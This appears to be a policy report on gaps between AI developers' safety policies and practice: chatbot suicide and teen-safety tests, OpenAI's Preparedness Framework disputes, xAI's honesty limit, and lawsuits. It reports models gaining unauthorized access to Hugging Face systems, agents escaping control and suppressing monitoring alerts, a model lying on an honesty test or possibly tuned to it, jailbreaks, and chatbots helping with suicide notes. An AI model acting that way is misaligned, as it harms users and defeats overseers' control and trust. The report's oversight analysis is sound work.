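System cards are harder to compare over time because developers change the tests along with the models, as Anthropic did between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1. The kinds of evidence developers publish are easier to track, and the gaps of late 2025 mostly remained in mid-2026. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external testing, but found that almost no company had a truly independent review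 of its safety tests. None had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do harm, for the flagship models in the index.

The reviewers also looked at testing before internal use, which SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use." In July, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before internal use. The November document requires a review before staff use, which at least partly meets that recommendation.

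### Why the dates do not show what caused the changes

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 caused the fuller frameworks or the looser promises. OpenAI's new review, for example, followed a state law on internal risks, a recommendation from the institute, and a frightening incident with one of the company's own models, any of which might have been enough to prompt it.

Several changes also came before January 2026. OpenAI's clause about competitors was already in its framework when Homewood and colleagues described it in 2025. By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had credited Google DeepMind with covering manipulation. These early changes don't rule out the law's influence, since companies had known since September 2025 that SB 53 was coming, but they make January a poor dividing line.

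The models were changing at the same time. The Carnegie report on SB 53 describes hypothetical risks becoming documented ones during the law's first year. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company with such a model would probably expand its cybersecurity tests whether or not a law required it.

European rules also overlap with California's. The Code of Practice called for frameworks and test reports from August 2025, and the AI Office gained enforcement powers a year later. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU, without separating the two.

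The law could also have encouraged Anthropic to drop its pause promise, because a developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties. If the pause promise appeared only in the voluntary policy, California might not have been able to enforce it. Stelling and colleagues considered the voluntary policy the more comprehensive of the two, which suggests that a company's most demanding promises may be outside the document that the law covers.

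It is also hard to tell whether SB 243 caused changes to chatbot safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reported in late October that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to respond better to users in distress, with help from mental health experts. OpenAI had already given parents controls over their children's accounts. SB 243 was law by then but would not take effect for two months, and OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The lawsuit and bad publicity could explain the changes without the law.

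A better study would compare companies that SB 53 covers with similar ones it does not. SaferAI has said it will keep its scoring method fixed, so it could score the 2026 frameworks the same way. If large developers gained 10 points on average and developers below the $500 million threshold gained 7, the law's contribution would look more like 3 points than 10. With only a dozen frameworks, though, one company's rewrite could change the result, and small developers might have copied the large ones.

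Inflection AI dated its crisis protocol ten days before SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, took effect, and the protocol cites the law in its opening paragraph. flrt ai says that it designed its detection to align with SB 243. Inflection AI's citation is stronger evidence that the law led it to publish a protocol than any comparison of dates. But the benchmarks for its chatbot, Pi, may be older than the page that mentions them, and only the company's test records would show whether the law changed how it tests.

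## Tests of chatbots against their providers' stated policies

Outsiders cannot read Inflection AI's test records, but they can send a chatbot messages and grade its replies. Researchers, journalists and child safety groups have often done this since 2024. They mostly graded the replies against clinicians' views of a good answer, so a chatbot could fail badly without breaking any of its provider's promises.

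### Repeated questions about suicide

Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer to each would help someone harm themselves, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. In October 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, and two of the researchers coded whether each of the 9,000 replies was a direct answer. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, calls this study the most methodologically robust evidence so far.

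No model directly answered any question in the riskiest group. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reported that ChatGPT directly answered questions in the next-riskiest group 78% of the time. Some of those questions were about which methods were most lethal. ChatGPT also tended to avoid harmless questions, such as one about online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. According to Associated Press' *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025), Anthropic said it would review the study, OpenAI said it was developing better tools to detect distress, and Google did not respond.

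The state laws on crisis protocols came after the study, and the researchers did not compare the answers with the companies' promises. The 78% would be inconsistent with a promise never to compare the lethality of methods, but not with a general promise to care about users' safety. The researchers also accessed the models through business cloud services, so users of the ChatGPT app may have seen different replies.

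None of the models gave a direct answer to the six riskiest questions, in 600 tries per model. But in 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini gave journalists detailed answers to some of the study's questions that clinicians had rated very high risk, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. The models had changed since October 2024, and the journalists may have used a different version of the product.

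### Long conversations and refused referrals

In August 2025, OpenAI told the Associated Press that its safeguards work best in "common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones. A test that found weaker safeguards in long exchanges would be consistent with that statement, and could measure how large the problem is.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025) found that chatbots responded appropriately to brief, clear messages about mental health, but that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. Meta replied that the test came before important updates, according to Education Week (2025). Another company pointed to its crisis hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications.

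*DistressBench* (2026), a more recent test, found a smaller gap. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. The average score was 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges. Incomplete help was a more common problem. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still left out at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service.

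*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, using 150 scripted conversations with each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. One language model judged whether each reply contained a referral. A second coded the rest of the content, and a researcher checked its coding of 100 replies.

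Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. The chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the subject had changed. Persistence did not necessarily mean good care, since only 2% of the replies that urged users to get help asked what was stopping them. All 17 chatbots made the referral that California's law calls for. As Nepal and colleagues point out, current laws don't specify what should happen after a user refuses help, so a provider could fully follow its protocol whether its chatbot kept asking about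 the user's safety or stopped.

A referral can also appear in a reply that does harm, and a company that counts referrals would record that reply as a success. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems and published the results in August 2026. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for several older ones. But a model might recommend support and, in the same reply, help with a farewell note, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

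OpenAI called the findings "encouraging progress," Google said Gemini was continuing to improve, and Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards work and where they can improve. The three companies had given Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs. Transluce found the apps generally no safer than the APIs, apart from banners with crisis resources. In Anthropic's own tests of a later model, Fable 5.1, its app did much better than the API. Differences in the model, the test or the app's instructions could explain the disagreement, so a company should report results for the product people use.

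### Accounts posing as teenagers

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts posing as three 13-year-olds and entered set prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In a larger run, the group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). ChatGPT usually gave a warning, but often complied once the researchers said the request was for a presentation or school project. The researchers deliberately asked for harmful material, so the share of dangerous responses does not show how often ordinary teenagers receive them.

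OpenAI's terms at the time required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if under 18. The researchers found that ChatGPT verified neither age nor consent. This is a serious weakness, but the terms are rules for users, so the test did not show that OpenAI broke a promise to check.

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, read the public policies of 25 chatbots and posed as teenagers in three crises: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

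| | General assistants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Had a policy on self-harm content | 10 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 22 of 30 conversations | 5 of 45 conversations |

General assistants often come from larger companies with more money for both lawyers and safety work, so the article's results don't show that written policies make chatbots safer. Comparing the seven companion chatbots that have a policy with the eight that don't would be fairer, but the article reports conduct only by type of chatbot. A chatbot that gave no referral also did not necessarily break its provider's policy, because a policy on self-harm content may not promise referrals.

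Telling a chatbot that its user is a teenager reduces some failures but not others. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots through their APIs in 32,555 simulated conversations. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, and a language model graded the replies on 22 criteria. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without an instruction about the user's age and 24.9% with one. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so these results cannot show that a company's promise about its own teen product is false.

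Some chatbots sold as therapists also failed to recognize indirect language. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy and companion bots. All reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three missed a girl's veiled reference to ending her life. In May 2026, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reported on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. Such apps often advertise clinical oversight but were frequently no safer than general chatbots. Bad replies do not prove the advertising false, because a clinician may oversee an app poorly.

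### ChatGPT for Teens and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and made unusually detailed written promises about it. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compared the product with several of those promises. Testers ran about 2,000 prompts between July 13 and August 17, and about 2,000 more between August 25 and September 28.

| OpenAI's wording | What testers saw | Broken? |
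|---|---|---|
| The model "should not enable" first-person violent roleplay for minors, even if it isn't graphic | It narrated a father's part in a shooting scene | Yes |
| ChatGPT should not "imply that it has feelings" | It named a favorite color and described what it enjoyed doing with people | Yes, in some replies |
| Parents receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations" | More than a dozen new accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account got an alert | Unclear, because "limited" is undefined |
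| Reminders "may encourage breaks" | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts | No |
| OpenAI "may use signals" to detect minors | Accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode, even when testers said they were 13 | No |

The promises with "should not" gave the testers something to check, while "may" protected OpenAI from results that would disappoint most parents.

The testers also measured crisis referrals. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Among replies to those prompts, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share with any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%, a change that chance could easily explain. Replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

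On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 77% of replies named a hotline after the launch, down from 88%. The other 23% appear to conflict with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT sends suicidal US users to the 988 line, though some prompts concerned self-harm or only hinted at suicide, and OpenAI could argue that its statement did not cover those.

OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It told the testers that a parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to a help page. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Parents who read the promise at launch could not have known about the delay, so the test made OpenAI's public documentation more accurate, whether or not it improves the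 alerts.

In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the testers did not calculate how often their graders agreed. The assessment also discloses that their institute takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates.

### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose a company tests its chatbot in 300 independent conversations with users at risk of suicide and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

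0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate it allows at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. The test therefore allows a failure rate of about 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 similar conversations. To lower this limit to 10 failures in 100,000, the company would need 30,000 conversations without a failure.

The conversations also have to be independent. If the company ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the chatbot handled every repeat the same way, it would really have only 30 results. The limit would then be about 9.5%. Most chatbots vary their replies somewhat, so the true figure would fall between 1% and 9.5%. The number of scenarios can therefore matter more than the headline number of trials:

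| Study | Trials per chatbot | Distinct material |
|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 3,000 replies | 30 questions |
| Mock and colleagues | About 1,800 conversations | 106 scenarios, in 983 variants |
| Transluce | About 650 conversations | 157 simulated users |
| Nepal and colleagues | 150 conversations | 15 opening messages |
| Brewster and colleagues | 3 conversations | 3 cases |

A company that publishes a test result should therefore give at least:

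- the number of failures, conversations and distinct scenarios
- what counted as a failure, including whether a reply with both a hotline and harmful help would pass
- the model version, the test date, and whether the test used the app or the API
- how it chose the scenarios, and how many involved long conversations, indirect language or refused help
- who graded the replies, and how often they agreed
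- roughly how many real conversations of this kind the chatbot has

Readers can use the last figure to convert a percentage into a number of people. A 1% failure rate means one person a month for an app with 100 such conversations a month, and 1,000 people a month for an app with 100,000.

### How to measure the effect of publication

These tests do not show whether publishing a policy makes a chatbot safer. They also use staged users. Nepal and colleagues' simulated user refused help in the same scripted words every time, while real people hesitate, explain themselves or change their minds. Using a fixed script makes chatbots easier to compare, but the failure rates may not hold for real users.

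The products also change during the research. Six of the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested were released during the study. Common Sense Media used the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched its new teen settings, but it could not separate their effects from those of changes to the underlying model. It also had no comparison with a similar provider that had made no new promises, which would have shown what might have happened anyway. Such a comparison is hard to find for California's SB 243 because the law covers companion chatbot providers of every size.

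Colorado could test the effect of publication when it publishes its first reports, due in July 2027. If the law gives the Department of Law enough freedom over timing, it could put the providers in random order, publish half the reports that autumn and the rest six months later. Every provider would have the same duty to write and file a report, so a difference between the two halves would be evidence about the effect of publication.

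Researchers would test each provider's consumer app every month, starting before the first reports appeared. They would use the same simulated users each time and keep the conversations secret so that companies could not tune their chatbots to them. Graders would not know the provider or the date. The researchers would also test an old open-weight model that nobody was updating, so a change in its score would mean that the grading had changed. Transluce already reuses its simulated users to compare models over time, and it plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

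The main weakness would be the small number of providers. Suppose 40 took part, and each one's failure rate typically moved by 10 percentage points over six months for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of publication, the effect would have to be about:

2.8 × 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 9 percentage points

The study could easily miss a real improvement of five points, and running more conversations with each chatbot would not help much.

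Providers in the second half would also know that their reports were about to appear and might improve early, as US manufacturers did before their first pollution figures came out. The study would then understate the effect of the duty to publish. To capture that early improvement, researchers would need results from before companies expected such a law, but they can no longer test the apps as they were then. Transluce could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, without the safeguards in place when the public used them.

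## Cases in which policy and practice were said to differ

Testers had trouble showing that OpenAI had broken its promises about ChatGPT for Teens, because the company had worded many of them with "may." It worded its framework on catastrophic risk more firmly, and critics accused it of violating the framework five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Attorneys general and bereaved families have made broader claims in court. Nearly all of these claims are still allegations, and the companies dispute most of them.

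### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required at this level. If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have violated SB 53.

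The safeguards in question address misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks at each danger level in one column and the required safeguards in another. The two sides rely on different columns and also disagree about the role of "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

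| Part of the framework | Wording | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | The critics': autonomy is not a condition |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | A model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's: the danger requires both abilities |
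| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | A potential response is a misalignment report if a model is High in any category | Slightly the critics' |

The last row helps the critics because the framework already suggests a misalignment report for an autonomous model with High capabilities. If the cybersecurity safeguards also applied only to autonomous models, they would largely repeat that suggestion. OpenAI could answer that the cybersecurity row turns a potential response into a requirement, and that a safeguard should apply only where the risk it addresses exists.

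OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

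If the critics' reading is right, OpenAI would have little defense, given its own account. The company had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report on internal use. The remaining question would be whether staff used the model on a large scale.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed a sound basis for deciding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it took the lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

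The system card contains some contrary evidence. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. This does not show that the model could carry out an attack without direction, but it makes a proper autonomy test more important.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has produced no public finding. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI centers on a later incident.

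### How ambiguous wording affects enforcement

A developer can violate SB 53 by misreading its own framework in good faith, so OpenAI's intentions would not settle the matter. But the state would have to persuade a court that the critics' reading was correct, or else prove that the model had long-range autonomy. Suppose it had a 60% chance of winning on the wording and, if that failed, a 25% chance of proving autonomy:

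0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine would be at most $700,000, compared with $1 million if the wording were clear and the other facts were certain. The difference is tiny for OpenAI. The prospect of a long argument over one table may do more than the lower expected fine to discourage a state from suing.

The timing of the clarification is a more serious problem, because OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model. It said it would correct the framework in a future version. If a developer can choose between two readings when it is ready to release a model, its earlier promise hardly constrains it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the company that wrote it, and legislators could adopt the same rule for frameworks.

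Before this dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework's wording did not commit the company to any particular practice. If they are right, an enforcer would struggle to prove almost any breach of it.

It is unclear which OpenAI document is enforceable under California's SB 53. In February, Nolan described the company's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July Nolan wrote that its Preparedness Framework was voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. If that is the only document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the company could break the Preparedness Framework without violating that requirement.

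### Claims about xAI and Google

A numerical limit makes a breach easier to spot. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of several other disputes, including one over such a limit. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

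xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release could not have violated it. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest or merely tuned it to the test, and the score alone doesn't show which.

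The claim that Google's practice differed from its policy relies more on inference. Google's framework commits it to testing an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12, 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied.

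The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after that launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro. If so, users had the new model for a week while Google cited evaluations of the old one. But the scores and dates don't prove which model was running, and Google may have done the required tests without publishing them.

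### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit centers on a July incident in which experimental OpenAI models gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state's case is therefore mainly about deception and danger to the public. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a company that breaks another statute may also be committing an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

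The state says OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that:

- it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its test environments were secure enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage
- it applied appropriate safeguards throughout development

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were insufficient, missed or ignored warning signs, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

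These assurances are broader than the promises in a typical framework. Deception law suits them better than SB 53's false-statement rule, which covers only statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Under deception law, the state must show what OpenAI said, what it did, and why the difference was likely to mislead, but it does not have to show that an incident could have killed 50 people.

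OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) may help the state. According to the paper, the company's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Whether this conflicts with OpenAI's earlier assurances depends on their exact wording. It would conflict with a promise to monitor all such runs constantly, but not with a promise to monitor the riskiest ones.

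The state also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents (models that act with little human direction) more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. Some of the undisclosed ones may have been minor, so the state would still need to show that leaving them out was misleading.

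California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and had strengthened its safeguards.

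California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount set for each. It would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one, but if the court counted each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the maximum for one defendant would be $2.5 billion.

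California Attorney General Rob Bonta's view of OpenAI has changed. In September 2025, he said the company's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide had "encouraged" him (Bloomberg, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). A year later he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30, 2026, he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The same day, he said his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

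OpenAI has also changed its position on regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company made this request after the incident, though it had once opposed the bill. The request does not affect whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true.

### Actions by other states and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that they suppressed internal safety warnings, marketed ChatGPT to children and falsely assured users that it was safe. The state also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. It seeks damages and an end to the alleged practices. Prosecutors had opened a separate criminal investigation in May after reviewing ChatGPT conversations with the accused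 gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but makes the other allegations only "upon information and belief," a common legal formula. The difference shows how publication can help an enforcer, since the state can read OpenAI's assurances itself but needs internal records or witnesses to prove that the company suppressed warnings.

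PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's public admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, had leaned toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. The statement confirms a fault in the model, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew about the fault before release or that it caused a particular death.

On August 3, 2026, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman about the July incident. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), said OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California, New York and Illinois, which have frontier AI laws, did not sign. The letter shows that other states can investigate AI testing under general laws, but it is a warning and does not find that OpenAI broke the law.

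The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including its testing policies and any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards. They also demanded that the company protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop certain internal cybersecurity tests until it had shown that it could run them safely. Records of staff complaints could show whether employees had noticed a gap between policy and practice, which the published documents would not reveal.

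The Federal Trade Commission is also using general consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not establish that either company deceived anyone.

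### Families' lawsuits and Meta's internal rules

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died sued OpenAI. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into about a week so that it could release the model before a Google event. In its response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It said that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

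Even if the parents are right that testing lasted a week, OpenAI did not necessarily break a written promise. A company that promises only to test a model before release can keep that promise with one day of testing. A jury could still find that testing for a week was careless. A policy that named the tests and the minimum time for them would let the family also argue that OpenAI broke its own policy.

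In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document that gave staff standards for the company's chatbots. The document allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples allowing such conversations were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibit content that sexualizes children. The company said it had removed the examples after Reuters asked about them.

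The conflict between Meta's public policy and its internal standards was unusually direct, because staff and contractors use such standards to decide which replies are acceptable. A reader of the public policy could not have discovered it. Outside testers might have found the bad replies, but Meta could have called them isolated failures. The child safety policy that California will require from providers could look equally reassuring. An auditor would be more likely to find such a conflict by comparing that policy with the instructions given to staff.

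### What exposed each gap

| Case | What exposed the alleged gap | What the company disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's system card, compared with its framework | That the framework required the safeguards |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | A score above xAI's published limit | That the limit covered a coding model |
| Google's Deep Think | A jump in performance, then a new model card | That the launch lacked adequate evaluations |
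| OpenAI's test environments | An incident, then a state investigation | The state's account of its safety practices |
| GPT-4o | A family's lawsuit after a death | Responsibility for the death |
| Meta's chatbot rules | A leak | That the examples reflected its policies |

In the first three cases, outsiders compared published documents and scores within days or weeks, without needing a subpoena. But those comparisons mostly concerned what a company had written about its tests. Problems inside a company became public through an incident, a leak or a lawsuit, sometimes after people had been hurt.

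According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it. A published policy could not have alerted outsiders to an attack that OpenAI itself had missed. Better monitoring might have detected it, and an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's monitoring covered the tests the company claimed to oversee.

Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI drew attention to the ambiguity in its own framework by writing about it in the system card. According to Boone, Bonta's November suit cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. Such consequences might lead a company to disclose less, though that also carries legal risk, since California criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too few incidents. A fixed duty to report incidents would leave companies less room to weigh these risks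 against each other.

### The missing record of promises kept

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies break their policies, because reporters rarely cover promises that are kept. If companies kept 90 of 100 promises, and reporters covered five of the broken ones and one of the kept ones, five-sixths of the stories would be about breaches, although only 10% of the promises were broken.

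The table may also make some companies look better than they are, because a breach inside a company may never become public and a vague promise may be impossible to break. xAI appears in the table partly because it published a numerical limit on how often its model may lie. A company that published no limit could not be criticized for exceeding it, even if its model lied more often.

A fairer sample would start with releases instead of disputes. Researchers could list every major model that several developers released in a year, identify the promises that applied to each, and ask for dated evidence that the company had kept them. They would need internal records to learn about models that a company delayed or abandoned. In a few published cases, a policy does appear to have changed what a developer did.

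### Policies that changed a release or slowed development

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned its misalignment safeguards. Fortune (2026) explained at the launch that OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a High-risk model without safeguards against misuse. The OpenAI system card links the High rating to three measures. The company monitored conversations for dangerous cybersecurity requests, restricted accounts that repeatedly made them, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

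Under its framework, OpenAI still decided how much protection was enough. In 1,375 hours of testing, its testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks," methods that reliably got around part of the safeguards. OpenAI judged that these should not block the model's release, partly because other safeguards remained and it planned to fix the weaknesses. The framework affected how OpenAI released the model, but it did not set a number of successful attacks that would have stopped the release.

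The case of Astra, a more powerful model, is clearer because OpenAI slowed its development. A model can reach the framework's higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

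After the July incident, several AI safety experts argued that the models involved had already reached this level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was reviewing the incident. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models appeared to qualify but acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. He also revived his group's February complaint, because models that had reportedly acted on their own for days seemed to have the autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

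On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold, and many other Astra tests and training jobs were waiting until they met stricter security requirements.

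OpenAI's slowdown is the strongest public evidence that a framework can change development, but the framework was only one cause. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and it had paused some work immediately after the incident, before it announced the possible Critical rating. A change in monitoring is easier to credit to the framework. When OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring requirement beyond training and evaluations to all use of the model with tools.

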